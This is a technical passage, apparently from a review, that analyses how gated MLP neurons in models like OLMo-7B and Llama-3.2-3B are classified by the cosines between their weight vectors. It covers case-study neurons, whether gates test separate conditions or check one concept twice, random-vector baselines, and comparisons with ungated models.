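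Atypical neurons arise most simply when two of the vectors are orthogonal and the remaining one lies halfway between them, at a cosine of 0.71 to each:

- If the output vector is in the middle, the neuron is an atypical enrichment neuron. Its read vectors are orthogonal, yet it writes the direction that both of them partly detect.
- If the linear input vector is in the middle, the neuron is an atypical conditional enrichment neuron. The gate feature alone now makes both readings positive, so the gate no longer tests for something separate.
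- If the gate vector is in the middle, the neuron is an atypical proportional change neuron. The linear input feature alone can open the gate.

A neuron whose output vector lies midway between its two read vectors is the two-dimensional detector of the previous section, with an output along the direction it detects. Although its read vectors are orthogonal, it does not count as conditional, because its gate vector is too similar to its output vector. Such neurons are rare, but OLMo-7B has 236 of them and only 24 typical enrichment neurons.

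### Two neurons from OLMo-7B

For case studies, Gerstner and Schütze looked for neurons whose output vectors single out a few tokens. They generally chose the neuron from each class with the sharpest outliers among its token scores. All six neurons are in the last four of OLMo-7B's 32 layers, where such output vectors tend to occur.

The "review" neuron, neuron 4737 in layer 28, is an enrichment neuron. Its strongest positive activation is 13.75, far larger than its strongest negative one of −2.25, which occurred on "this" in "The answer's at the bottom of this post". This fits the prototype, in which both readings have the same sign and the activation is never negative.

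However, the neuron only narrowly qualifies for this label. Its gate–output cosine is 0.505, and the cosine between its read vectors is 0.529. If the gate–output cosine were 0.01 lower, the neuron would count as atypical conditional enrichment, because its read vectors are too similar for a typical case. If the read vectors were slightly less similar, it would count as an atypical enrichment neuron. Neither change would noticeably alter its behaviour.

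The three cosines also determine what share of the output vector's squared length lies in the plane of the two read vectors. This share is (p² + q² − 2pqr)/(1 − r²), or 52% for this neuron. The linear input vector alone accounts for 50%, so nearly all of the gate vector's overlap with the output is shared with the linear input vector. The other 48% is orthogonal to both read vectors, even though vocabulary projection gives "review" for all three vectors.

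Neuron 10972 in layer 30 is a proportional change neuron for "when". Its gate–output cosine is 0.58, its linear input–output cosine is −0.42, and the cosine between its read vectors is −0.45. The gate and output vectors both point away from "when", so the gate is open when the model is not predicting "when". One direction of the linear input vector corresponds to "when", and the opposite direction corresponds to tokens such as "timing" and "dates".

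If the stream contains something about time but not "when", the gate is open and the linear reading is negative, so the neuron subtracts its "minus when" output, which promotes "when". This effect grows as the stream represents time-related tokens more strongly. If those tokens are also absent, the activation becomes positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further. The promoting response is stronger in the data, with a most extreme activation of −6.14, compared with 2.67 for the suppressing response.

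One large negative activation occurred on the last word of "puts you on multiple webpages at", where "when" would be an odd continuation. The text continued with "as soon as", but Gerstner and Schütze also found what looks like another copy of the passage, which reads "at when". They suspect that both are machine-made paraphrases of a text that said "at once", since "when" and "as soon as" can each replace "once" in other sentences. Many of the neuron's largest negative activations do occur on "at" where the context calls for "at once". If Gerstner and Schütze are right, the neuron learned a regularity of badly paraphrased web pages, which its weights alone would not have suggested.

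The "when" neuron also fits its prototype poorly. In the prototype, the linear input is unrelated to the output, but the top token of this neuron's linear input vector is "when", the same token that the output suppresses or promotes. If the cosine between the linear input and output vectors were −0.51 instead of −0.42, the neuron would be classified as an atypical depletion neuron.

### How much a cutoff of 0.5 settles

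The cutoff of 0.5 is very strict relative to chance, at 32 standard deviations from zero in OLMo-7B. The "orthogonal output" class therefore contains many neurons whose outputs are far from orthogonal to what they read. The case study for that class, a neuron that promotes "there", has a gate–output cosine of −0.41, 26 standard deviations from zero. An older scheme based only on output vectors left 99% of OLMo-7B's neurons unlabeled. The new classification labels every neuron, partly by putting more than half of the model's neurons in a residual class.

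The same cutoff is lenient as a description of what a neuron writes. At a linear input–output cosine of 0.5, the neuron writes 1.7 times as much in other directions as along the direction it amplifies. Even at 0.8, it writes three quarters as much in other directions.

Almost no neurons match the prototypes. Gerstner and Schütze plotted individual neurons and found a large cluster near conditional enrichment in most layers, but well inside the circle. They compare this with GPT-2, where the read–write cosine rarely goes beyond ±0.8. They also expected a cluster of orthogonal output neurons around the origin and found none. Many orthogonal output neurons belong to clusters centred above or below the origin, so they too tend to strengthen or weaken what they read, but less than the cutoff requires.

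Gerstner and Schütze prefer the word "enrichment" to "magnification" because a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes a vector with a cosine of 0.6 to "Ireland" reinforces the country but also adds something new, which might be "Dublin". The cosine measures how much new material the neuron adds but doesn't measure what that material means. In the last layers, the enrichment neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined seemed to write the same concept that they read, despite cosines of only 0.6 to 0.7.

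A gate can read the same concept as a neuron's other vectors even when its cosine with the output vector is below the cutoff. One of Gerstner and Schütze's conditional enrichment neurons has a gate–output cosine of 0.41, yet "well" appears in the vocabulary projections of all three of its vectors. It behaves much like the "review" neuron, whose gate–output cosine is only 0.09 higher. Gerstner and Schütze attribute part of this similarity to the boundary between conditional and unconditional classes, which they call somewhat arbitrary. They attribute the rest to double checking, in which two quite different read vectors test for a single concept. The label "conditional" therefore describes the angles between a neuron's vectors, and showing that the neuron depends on a second feature requires separate evidence.

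### Strengthening and weakening neurons

Dam and Gopalakrishnan drop the cutoff and use plainer names. They call a neuron strengthening if the cosine between its linear input and output vectors is positive, and weakening otherwise. They ignore the gate vector, so enrichment and conditional enrichment neurons are all strengthening, depletion and conditional depletion neurons are all weakening, and neurons in the remaining two classes are split between the two groups. The "when" neuron, whose cosine is −0.42, moves from the proportional change class to the weakening class.

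Strictly, they use the sign of a weighted dot product instead of the cosine. Each coordinate counts in proportion to the learned scale that the normalisation step applies to it:

s = Σᵢ γᵢ (w_in)ᵢ (w_out)ᵢ

Here γᵢ is the scale for coordinate i. The weighting can change the label of a neuron whose vectors are nearly orthogonal. For example, with w_in = (1, −2), w_out = (1, 1) and scales of 3 and 1, the ordinary dot product is −1 but s is 1. If the read vectors already include the scales, s is the ordinary dot product and has the same sign as the cosine.

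The weighted product describes how a neuron responds to a small change in the stream. If the gate reading stays fixed, a change along some direction alters the linear reading, and the neuron writes a multiple of w_out in response. Averaged over all directions, the part of this response that lies along the original change is proportional to Swish(w_gate · x) × s. Dam and Gopalakrishnan sum this quantity over a whole layer, so thousands of weakly aligned neurons, most of which a cutoff of 0.5 would exclude, can matter as much as a few strongly aligned ones.

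In a layer of random weights, the split by sign would class half of the neurons as strengthening, while the cutoff would class practically all of them as orthogonal output. Dam and Gopalakrishnan count between 53% and 91% of neurons as strengthening in the middle layers of ten gated models, and the lower end of that range is barely above the 50% expected by chance. The sign is therefore weak evidence about any single neuron's function. A cosine above 0.5 is much stronger evidence that a neuron's reading and writing are related, but it does not show what else the neuron writes.

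## Whether the two read vectors test one concept or two

A gated neuron whose read vectors point in different directions may test for two things, such as "review" and "a verb is expected", or it may test for one thing twice, using different evidence each time. Gerstner and Schütze call the second case double checking and believe that many neurons do it. A neuron that double checks needs only one label, but a description of a conditional detector has to name both the feature and the condition, because the detector passes on the feature only when the condition holds. The angles between the weight vectors are often compatible with either case.

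### Three neurons that seem to check twice

Gerstner and Schütze see double checking in three of their six case studies from OLMo-7B.

Neuron 9766 in layer 28 promotes "well". The top tokens for its gate vector are forms of "well", and "far" and "high" are at the opposite end of the ranking. The linear input vector resembles the output vector (cosine 0.60), whose top tokens are also forms of "well". In the sample of 20 million tokens from Dolma, OLMo's training data, the strongest activation was 18.63, on "Oh" in "Could have saved myself some time. Oh, well". The strongest negative activation was only −3.66, on "more" just before "fully".

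Neuron 10900 in layer 29 promotes "these". Its gate vector points towards "today" and "nowadays" and away from "these". Its linear input vector points roughly away from the output vector (cosine −0.58), so it also gives a positive reading when the stream points away from "these". The strongest activation, 12.79, came at the end of "social media tools change and come and go at the drop of a hat". A full stop came next, but "these days" would also have been plausible. The strongest negative activation, −2.18, was in a French sentence.

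Neuron 4180 in layer 29 promotes "there". Its gate vector points towards "here" and "therein" and away from "there", and its linear input vector points towards "here" and "in". The strongest activation, 14.41, was on "here or", just before "there". Gerstner and Schütze think that the two read vectors detect different aspects of the same expectation, that a word for a place comes next. The strongest negative activation, −2.31, came directly after a "there", where the neuron made a second "there" less likely.

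The "these" neuron is the least convincing of the three. Gerstner and Schütze describe its read vectors as two independent ways of checking that "these" is absent from the stream. But "these" is absent at almost every position in ordinary text, so checking twice would hardly narrow the neuron's response. A prediction like "today" or "nowadays" is much rarer. Gerstner and Schütze also attribute that check to both read vectors, but the tokens they list for it come from the gate vector. One could equally call the neuron conditional, since it promotes "these" when the model predicts a word for the present but does not yet predict "these".

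The published cosines give a rough idea of how much each gate vector adds. The gate vector is the sum of a part along the linear input vector and a part perpendicular to it, and only the perpendicular part can provide evidence that the linear input vector doesn't. With p = cos(w_gate, w_out), q = cos(w_in, w_out) and r = cos(w_gate, w_in), the cosine between the perpendicular part and the output vector is (p − qr)/√(1 − r²).

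| Neuron | Cosine between the read vectors | Isotropic inputs with both readings positive | Cosine of the gate's perpendicular part with the output vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "well" | 0.48 | 33% | 0.14 |
| "these" | 0.50 | 33% | −0.24 |
| "there" | −0.03 | 25% | −0.40 |

In both the "well" and "these" neurons, the two read vectors are about 60° apart, so the second vector shrinks the region from half of all directions to a third. The cosine between the two vectors is about 30 standard deviations from zero in each neuron. It is also just below 0.5, the cutoff above which these neurons would count as atypical members of their classes.

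If the output vector of the "well" neuron stands for the concept "well", the gate provides some evidence of its own. The cosine of 0.14 between the gate's perpendicular part and the output vector is nine standard deviations above chance, but only 2% of that part's squared length lies along the output vector. The other 98% reads something unknown, which could include a separate condition. The same calculation is less informative for the "there" neuron, which writes a different word from the one it reads. Its cosine of −0.40 mostly reflects that the gate opens more readily when the model is not already predicting "there".

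### How the neurons were selected and read

To find neurons whose output vectors single out a few tokens, Gerstner and Schütze calculated the excess kurtosis of the cosines between each output vector and all the tokens' output embeddings. Excess kurtosis measures how extreme the outliers are and is zero for a normal distribution. Only 1,729 of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons, or 0.5%, exceeded their threshold of 231.

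They chose the highest-scoring neuron in every class except orthogonal output, where they took the clearest example among the neurons that an automatic rule had labelled as suppressing tokens. The rule was unreliable, and the neuron they chose promotes "there".

Double checking is supposed to explain typical conditional enrichment neurons, but only 48 of the 121,673 in OLMo-7B passed the filter. These neurons are most common in the early-middle layers, whereas the "well" neuron is in layer 28 of 32. Gerstner and Schütze warn that their interpretations may not apply to earlier layers or to neurons that are harder to interpret.

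The filter does not use the read vectors, so it did not directly favour neurons whose read vectors agree. But the class definition requires a conditional enrichment neuron's linear input vector to have a cosine above 0.5 with its output vector, so if the output vector stands for "well", the linear input vector will almost certainly point towards "well" too. Only the gate's resemblance to "well" is a separate finding.

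Vocabulary projection may also make two concepts look like one, because it describes a vector by tokens, and a condition such as "a verb is expected" has no token of its own. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) examined what drives the neurons of an ungated model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Somewhat more than a quarter of the drive fell on tokens that the embedding groups into a category. The rest had no name in the vocabulary, but grammatical categories emerged when Oskin sorted it by the earlier component that supplied it. If gated neurons are similar, a projection of the gate vector could show the word it shares with the linear input and miss the grammatical condition.

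Looking at the strongest activations doesn't show whether the two read vectors test one concept or two. The activation is a product, so it is largest where both readings are large. The top texts therefore pass both tests in either case. Texts in which only one reading is large are more informative. GLUScope can show some of these, because Gerstner and Schütze record the most extreme gate readings and linear readings separately from the most extreme activations.

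None of the case studies changed a neuron or its input and measured the effect. Gerstner and Schütze planned ablation experiments, which involve removing neurons to see how the model's output changes, but they wanted to find out what whole classes of neurons contribute. Removing an entire neuron would not show what each of its read vectors detects.

### Why the geometry is weak evidence

The argument for double checking starts from the fact that two orthogonal vectors can both have a cosine of 0.71 with a third. The normalised sum of any two orthogonal vectors meets this condition, and two random read vectors would have such a direction too. The geometry therefore shows that double checking is possible, but whether a neuron does it depends on whether the model uses the shared direction for a recognisable concept.

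A close match between the normalised sum of a neuron's read vectors and a token's embedding would be hard to explain by chance. Among 50,000 random directions in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.07 with it. A cosine of 0.5 between the sum and the embedding of "well" would therefore be strong evidence that both read vectors help to detect "well". Inspecting lists of top tokens is a weaker test, because every vector has top tokens and people easily find themes in them. A useful control would be to swap gate vectors between neurons in the same layer and see how often people still find a concept common to both read vectors.

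Orthogonality may even be slight evidence against double checking. Suppose both read vectors have cosine c with a concept and are otherwise unrelated. Their cosine with each other is then c². At c = 0.71, this is 0.5, so the two vectors should be about 60° apart. They can be orthogonal only if their components perpendicular to the concept point in exactly opposite directions. This happens in the two-dimensional example of (1, 0) and (0, 1), where only one dimension is perpendicular to the concept. In a 4,096-dimensional space, 4,095 dimensions are perpendicular to it, so the components would be opposite only if training made them so.

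In the "well" and "these" neurons, with cosines of 0.48 and 0.50, the two read vectors look like detectors that overlap in this ordinary way. Most gated neurons have cosines much closer to zero, as expected if their read vectors detect unrelated concepts or share a concept only weakly (at c = 0.3, the cosine is 0.09). The two vectors could still share a concept strongly if look-alikes on both sides of it have led training to make the other parts of the vectors point in opposing directions.

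A simpler explanation for the orthogonality is that random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so read vectors that start out random will stay nearly orthogonal unless training aligns them. To support the suggestion that double checking causes the orthogonality, one would need to show that the two read vectors share concepts more strongly than random pairs do, not just that they are orthogonal.

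### Concepts that can be split or joined

Gerstner and Schütze briefly describe 42 more OLMo-7B neurons. They did not choose these systematically, and often noticed a neuron because it activated strongly on some named entity. For most, they looked only at the weights.

Neuron 8607 in layer 25 may be the best example of double checking in the collection. Its linear input vector is not very similar to its gate vector, yet both point towards tokens related to cities. The linear reading seems to check whether the word really means a city. When the gate is open and the linear reading is negative, the neuron promotes places that are not cities, such as national governments or villages. This makes sense for a word like "Paris", which can refer to the French government.

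Other neurons look more like conjunctions. The gate vector of neuron 9734 in layer 29 responds to the East in a broad sense, including Iran, Kashmir and Ukraine. The linear input vector responds mostly to male first names. The neuron activates on "Muhammad". One could say it combines two concepts, or that it detects the single concept "man's name from the East".

One read vector of neuron 3143 in layer 30 responds to words such as "officials" and "spokesman", and the other to words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly". Gerstner and Schütze call these groups "authorities" and "uncertainty". They could not explain why the neuron activates on "Philippines". Both groups of words are common in news reports, so even these two vectors might test for one concept.

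Any conjunction can be given a single name, so whether the vectors test one concept or two has to be judged by how their readings behave. If the two readings nearly always rise and fall together, it matters little whether they are called two checks on one concept or checks on two concepts. If the gate is often closed on text that contains the feature, the gate is testing a separate condition.

### Correlation between the two readings

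Researchers could record both readings at many positions in ordinary text and calculate their correlation. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the normalised stream, the covariance of the readings is w_gateᵀ Σ w_in. For isotropic inputs, the correlation equals the cosine between the vectors, so orthogonal read vectors give uncorrelated readings. In real text, orthogonal vectors would still give correlated readings if both detected the same concept.

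The correlation over all positions can still be low when the concept is rare. Suppose a concept occurs at 1% of positions with strength 5, against noise with a standard deviation of 1, and two orthogonal read vectors each have a cosine of 0.71 with it. The overall correlation is then 0.11. But at positions where the gate reading exceeds 3, the concept is present 84% of the time, and the linear reading averages about 3.0. If the gate tested for an unrelated condition, the linear reading would average roughly zero at these positions. The value of one reading where the other is unusually high is therefore more informative than the overall correlation.

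Gerstner and Schütze have released data close to this. For every neuron in OLMo-7B, the data include how often each of the four sign combinations occurs and the average readings within each.

Sign counts alone cannot show whether the readings are correlated. The "again" neuron's read vectors are similar, but its readings usually have opposite signs. A constant component in the stream could cause this even if the readings rise and fall together. The test therefore requires the readings themselves, with their averages subtracted.

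A high correlation would not settle the question either, because different concepts can occur together. Words like "officials" and "allegedly" would produce correlated readings because they appear in the same articles. Distinguishing one concept from two that occur together requires an intervention.

### Removing a concept from one read vector

Replacing a read vector w with w − (w · f)f removes its component along f, the unit direction of a concept. In a neuron that checks twice for f, removing f from either read vector should greatly weaken the response to f. In a conditional detector, removing f from the linear input vector should have this effect, but removing it from the gate vector should change little.

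The idealised neuron with orthogonal read vectors of length 1 has an activation of 7.55 when a target of strength 4 lies halfway between them. Removing the target direction f from either vector reduces that vector's reading of the target, and therefore the activation, to zero. The direction f must come from somewhere other than the neuron's own weights, such as the average difference between texts with and without the concept. If f were the sum of the read vectors, every neuron with orthogonal read vectors would appear to double check.

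A less drastic version adds a small amount of f to the stream. Dam and Gopalakrishnan derive the response of a whole gated MLP to such a change. For a single neuron with gate reading g and linear reading l, ignoring normalisation, the activation changes per unit of f by

Swish′(g) · l · (w_gate · f) + Swish(g) · (w_in · f)

where Swish′ is the slope of Swish. The first term is the effect through the gate and the second is the effect through the linear input. If a neuron double checks for f, both terms should be substantial where f is present. Dam and Gopalakrishnan use the formula for a different purpose, and add it up over neurons and directions. In their main intervention, they remove what the previous layer wrote from the MLP's input, which changes both readings at once. This opened or closed the gates of 9% to 13% of neurons, but it does not show which read vector detected what.

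*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of how small language models represent whether a statement is true, comes closest to testing the two readings separately. In these models, a direction in the stream separates true statements from false ones, and the MLP one layer after the layer where this direction is clearest tends to write against it. The experiment held either the MLP's gate readings or its linear readings fixed. The study concludes that the linear input, not the gate, carries the write against the truth direction.

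If the neurons mostly checked for truth twice, the two interventions should have similar effects. The result therefore favours a division of labour in which the linear input carries the content and the gate responds to something else. But the result covers only one property, tested in whole layers of models with at most 3 billion parameters, and some neurons could double check even if the layer as a whole does not. The difference could also come from the formula above, in which a change in the linear reading is multiplied by Swish(g) and a change in an open gate's reading is multiplied by roughly l. If gate readings are typically larger than linear readings where it matters, changes in the linear input will have more effect even when both vectors detect the same concept equally well.

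### Changing the condition and keeping the feature

Researchers can use prompts to check a suspected condition without changing the model. "She finished the novel and sat down to write a" and "Before the paper can appear, two referees must" both make "review" a plausible next word, but the first needs a noun and the second needs a verb. A neuron's gate should be open only in the second prompt if it tests for "a verb is expected", and in both if it tests for "review".

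For the "well" neuron, one could compare the gate's response after "Oh,", "She did the job very" and "They drilled an oil". If the gate responded only after "Oh,", it would be testing for an interjection. The prompts must make "well" about equally likely, because otherwise a weaker gate reading might only reflect weaker evidence for the word. One would also need many prompts of each kind to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

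No one seems to have published a test of this kind on trained gated neurons. The closest example in an ungated model is a circuit that Oskin installed, in which an attention head marks a certain token and a neuron two layers above reads the mark. The neuron took effect only where the token had occurred earlier in the text.

The condition in this circuit reaches the neuron through the residual stream, so even a neuron with a single read vector can depend on a condition. Oskin built the circuit deliberately, so it does not show how often training produces neurons that work this way.

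## How common conditional detectors are

The number of conditional detectors depends on the criterion. Nearly all gated neurons could qualify if the criterion is the angle between their read vectors, because the gate vector and the linear input vector of most neurons are close to orthogonal and so measure different things. Gerstner and Schütze's conditional enrichment class is narrower, because its neurons must also write along the direction that their linear input vector reads. It covers about a fifth of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and a third in OLMo-7B. A behavioural criterion matters most for describing a neuron. It requires the gate to let a feature through in some contexts and block it in others, depending on a different feature. No one seems to have counted the neurons that meet it.

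The conditional enrichment class also leaves out some neurons that may behave conditionally. Suppose one neuron promotes "review" when "review" is present and a verb is expected, and another promotes "publish" under the same conditions. Both depend on a condition, but the second belongs to the orthogonal output class. Counting the neurons in the conditional enrichment class could therefore underestimate the number of conditional detectors as well as overestimate it.

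### Class counts in twelve models

Gerstner and Schütze classified every MLP neuron in Gemma-2-2B and 9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, OLMo-1B and 7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and 7B, and Yi-6B. They describe Llama-3.2-3B in the most detail and consider it representative. In this model, 25% of neurons have an output vector whose cosine with at least one read vector has an absolute value above 0.5. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons, or about a fifth of all neurons in the model. Enrichment, depletion, conditional depletion and proportional change neurons together make up less than 5% of all neurons, and the other 75% are orthogonal output neurons.

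The neurons that write along a direction they read are most common in layers 7 to 11 of 28, where they make up as much as 50% of the neurons. If their share were 50% in all five layers, those layers would contain 36% of these neurons while being 18% of the model's layers. OLMo-7B has a larger share of conditional enrichment neurons, with 121,673 out of 352,256, or 35%, even without the atypical ones.

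These shares are sensitive to the cutoff of 0.5 because it runs through the middle of a cluster of cosine values. If four fifths of the 50% in Llama's early-middle layers are conditional enrichment neurons, then about 40% of all neurons there have a linear input–output cosine above 0.5, and the median must be slightly below 0.5. If the cosines in such a layer were normally distributed with a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.15, 42% of neurons would exceed 0.5, but 68% would exceed 0.4 and only 19% would exceed 0.6. The count is therefore a rough indication of where the cluster lies, not a measure of the size of a separate group of neurons.

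In all twelve models, the median linear input–output cosine is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. In the last three layers of Llama-3.2-3B (25 to 27), the main cluster moves below zero and a new cluster appears near the depletion prototype, where the gate vector is also aligned with the output vector. Relatively few late-layer neurons write along a direction they read, and those that do are often depletion or proportional change neurons. Many late-layer neurons have cosines between −0.5 and 0 and count as orthogonal output neurons, so the negative median does not mean that most are depletion neurons.

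Gerstner and Schütze connect this shift with the "stages of inference" that Lad and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which earlier layers build up features and the last layers remove those that aren't useful for predicting the next token. Enrichment would then belong to the earlier stage and depletion to the later one. The only evidence for this hypothesis is the layers in which the classes occur.

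The first layer also varies considerably between models. Some models, including OLMo, have a second cluster of conditional depletion neurons, but Llama-3.2-3B does not. In some models, the last layer has a group of neurons close to conditional enrichment. The twelve models are not independent observations because, as Dam and Gopalakrishnan point out, Llama-3.2-1B was made by pruning and distilling larger Llama 3.1 models. Agreement across the six families is therefore better evidence than agreement among the Llamas.

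### What random vectors would give

Some of these results are far from what random weights would produce, and others are close to it.

| Measurement | Random, isotropic vectors | Trained gated models |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two read vectors | mean 0, standard deviation 0.018 in Llama-3.2-3B | mostly close to 0 |
| Neurons with a linear input–output cosine above 0.5 | practically none | about 20% in Llama-3.2-3B, 35% in OLMo-7B |
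| Share of those neurons with a gate–output cosine below 0.5 in size | practically 100% | 99.8% in OLMo-7B |
| Strengthening neurons in the middle layers | 50% | 53% to 91% |
| Gates closed at a given token | 50% | 62% to 83% |

Random read vectors are also nearly orthogonal. In Llama-3.2-3B, their cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.018, so the observed cosines would show that training favours orthogonality only if their standard deviation were smaller than that. Calling them "close to zero" is too imprecise for this comparison. A cosine of 0.05 looks like zero on a plot that runs from 0 to 1, but it is almost three standard deviations from the mean for random vectors.

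Training may simply have little reason to change the initial angle. Let δ be the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's activation, g the gate reading and l the linear reading. A small step of plain gradient descent, with step size η, on a single token changes the dot product of the read vectors by approximately

Δ(w_gate · w_in) = −η δ (g · Swish(g) + l² · Swish′(g))

The bracket is positive whenever the gate is open. Tokens where a higher activation would reduce the loss therefore pull the read vectors together, and tokens where a lower activation would reduce it push them apart. If the two kinds of token are about equally common, their effects tend to cancel, and the vectors stay nearly orthogonal even if orthogonality itself has no benefit.

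Near-orthogonal gates also make the label "conditional" almost automatic. If a neuron's linear input and output vectors are aligned and its gate vector is random, the gate–output cosine will fall far below the cutoff, and the neuron will count as conditional. In OLMo-7B, only 260 neurons have both cosines above 0.5, compared with 121,673 conditional enrichment neurons. This imbalance is not evidence that training selects orthogonal read vectors for more precise detection, because random gate vectors would produce practically no unconditional neurons and make the imbalance even greater. Random gate vectors don't explain the 260 exceptions or the depletion neurons in the last layers, whose three vectors all lie close to one line, so training has to account for both.

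Linear input and output vectors, by contrast, are far more aligned with each other than isotropic vectors would be, but isotropic vectors are a weak baseline. If every linear input and output vector in a layer had a cosine of 0.7 with some common direction, even a linear input vector and an output vector from unrelated neurons would typically have a cosine of about 0.49.

Shuffling the pairs within a layer gives a stricter baseline. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, kept each layer's read and output vectors and changed only which output vector went with which read vector. Any direction that all the vectors share survives the shuffling. Let J be the matrix that turns a small change in the stream into the resulting change in the MLP's output, S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 its symmetric part, and K = (J − Jᵀ)/2 the remainder. Their score is

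C = (‖S‖² − ‖K‖²) / (‖S‖² + ‖K‖²)

For a layer with a single neuron, C is the squared cosine between the direction the neuron responds to and the direction it writes, so it is high for both strengthening and weakening neurons.

Oh and colleagues trained ungated models with 29 million to 405 million parameters, using three random seeds per size. Every trained model scored higher than all 999 random re-pairings of its own vectors, while the scores of untrained models fell within the range of their re-pairings. They report the same separation in released models. The released models they study include the gated OLMo-1B.

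In the middle layers, only about a third of the symmetry came from neurons that write along their own read directions. The rest came from pairs of neurons that each read what the other writes, and counting neurons individually misses this alignment between neurons.

Oh and colleagues also shuffled the output vectors during training and then let training continue. Each output vector turned towards the one that its new read vector had in an undisturbed run, while the read vectors barely moved. When they shuffled at any of three earlier points, the loss recovered completely, but the cosine between the retrained and original output vectors reached only about 0.5. Training therefore creates the alignment, but a model can perform equally well with different pairs of read and output vectors.

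The share of strengthening neurons is harder to interpret. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's range covers the layers from one eighth to five eighths of the way through each model. For 60,000 random neurons, the share would have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, so even 53% is well above chance. But that share could arise if 6% of neurons were systematically strengthening and the other 94% split evenly. A share of 91% would likewise require 82% to be systematically strengthening. The alignment also increased during training in all the gated runs that Dam and Gopalakrishnan followed.

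### What closed gates say about behaviour

Dam and Gopalakrishnan found most gates closed in sixteen educational web documents, each cut to 192 tokens. We would expect this if most neurons were conditional detectors whose conditions were seldom met, but the share of closed gates depends much more on a gate's threshold than on the rarity of what it detects. Suppose a gate detects a feature present at 1% of tokens and its reading is symmetric noise around zero everywhere else. With no threshold, this gate would be closed at only 49.5% of tokens.

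A constant shift in the gate reading would be enough to produce the observed shares of open gates. If the readings are normally distributed, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations closes 62% of gates, and a shift of 0.95 closes 83%. The constant component of the residual stream could cause this shift. If removing it opened another 30 percentage points of gates, as in Tuomi's experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of open gates in Dam and Gopalakrishnan's models would rise from 17–38% to 47–68%, which is close to the half expected with no threshold. The models differ, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

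A gate with a threshold can still test for a feature, and the threshold makes it open by accident less often. But we can't tell from the closed gates whether such a test takes place.

An average over neurons also doesn't show how individual gates behave. If 75% of gates are closed at a typical token, each gate might be closed on 75% of tokens, or 75% of the gates might always be closed and the rest always open. A gate makes a neuron's response conditional only if it is open on some tokens and closed on others.

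The GLUScope data include frequencies for individual neurons. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between a neuron's linear input–output cosine and how often its gate is open. Their published code for this calculation uses layer 15, near the middle of the model. Neurons that write along their linear input vector, as conditional enrichment neurons do, thus tend to have their gates open less often than neurons that write against it. The "again" neuron, a depletion neuron in the last layer, fits this pattern, with its gate open on somewhere between 68% and 83% of tokens.

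This correlation could arise because enrichment neurons detect more specific conditions than depletion neurons, or merely because their gates have higher thresholds. One could separate these explanations by removing the stream's average direction, as Tuomi did, and recalculating the correlation. If it disappeared, the gates of strengthening neurons would differ from other gates mainly in how they read a constant. If it persisted, the next step would be to find which features open the gates of strengthening neurons.

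Even then, how often a gate is open does not show whether it tests for a separate condition. Consider two neurons whose gates are each open at 25% of tokens and whose linear input vectors both detect a feature present at 1% of tokens. If the first neuron's gate is open at 98% of the tokens with the feature, its gate and linear input probably detect the same thing. If the second neuron's gate is open at 25% of those tokens, its opening does not depend on the feature, and the neuron could be a conditional detector. Confirming this would require finding another feature that predicts when the gate opens. Both neurons would contribute equally to the overall share of closed gates and, if their linear input–output cosines were equal, to the correlation as well.

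### Reading and writing in ungated models

An ungated neuron has only one read vector, so it cannot belong to the conditional classes. Strong alignment between reading and writing is not specific to gated models, however. The older, ungated models also have it, but mostly with the opposite sign.

Gerstner and Schütze compare their results with two studies from 2024. In GPT-2, which uses GELU, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that write against what they read are mostly in the earlier layers, whereas in gated models they are mostly in the later ones. According to Oh and colleagues, Gurnee's group also found nearly opposite read and output vectors in most of the neurons that are active very often, but did not explain why. In OPT, which uses ReLU, Voita and colleagues found early-layer neurons that detect particular tokens and then suppress them. They identified these neurons by their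 activations, so the read and output vectors may or may not point in opposite directions.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the median read–write cosine in three ungated models and found −0.362 in Pythia-160m, −0.096 in GPT-2 and −0.102 in GPT-2 medium. Pythia-160m and GPT-2 have 768 dimensions, so if the read and write directions were random, the cosines of individual neurons would have a standard deviation of 0.036. The typical Pythia-160m neuron is therefore ten standard deviations from zero, and the typical GPT-2 neuron is less than three. Chance still can't explain the GPT-2 median, because the median over tens of thousands of random neurons would almost certainly be within about 0.001 of zero.

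Oh and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models they trained. In three ungated models with 405 million parameters, 83.2% of neurons write against the direction they read, compared with half before training. In smaller models with four to twelve layers, almost no early-layer neurons write along the direction they read, except in the first layer of the twelve-layer models. The share rises to between a quarter and a half in the second half of these models. This trend is roughly the reverse of the one in gated models, where cosines are positive in the early layers and negative in the late ones.

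The negative sign depends on the order of words in the training text. When Oh and colleagues trained small models on web text with its tokens in random order, the cores (the sixteen most strongly coupled neurons in each layer) no longer wrote mostly against what they read, though the read and output vectors were still paired non-randomly. Models trained on normally ordered web pages, stories, news and books all developed the negative sign within the first few percent of training. Oh and colleagues do not establish why training produces this arrangement.

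Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have a quite different internal structure from older ones. Their comparison does not show that the gate causes the difference, because the models also differ in their training data and often in how they normalise the stream. Weights with opposite signs can also have similar effects in the two kinds of model. An active ungated neuron with opposed read and output vectors shrinks the direction it reads, and so does a gated neuron with aligned vectors while its gate is closed. Oh and colleagues found that the weights in the first layers of OLMo-1B suggest amplification of what those layers read, but the layers' measured response to small changes in the stream shows the opposite. A large count of conditional enrichment neurons therefore does not mean that a layer strengthens what it reads at most tokens.

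## What a neuron does when its gate is closed or its signs disagree

A strengthening neuron amplifies the direction it reads only when its gate is open. When the gate is closed, the neuron slightly shrinks that direction, because Swish and GELU are negative for negative inputs. Most gates are closed at a typical token, so this weak, reversed response is more common than amplification.

### The four sign combinations

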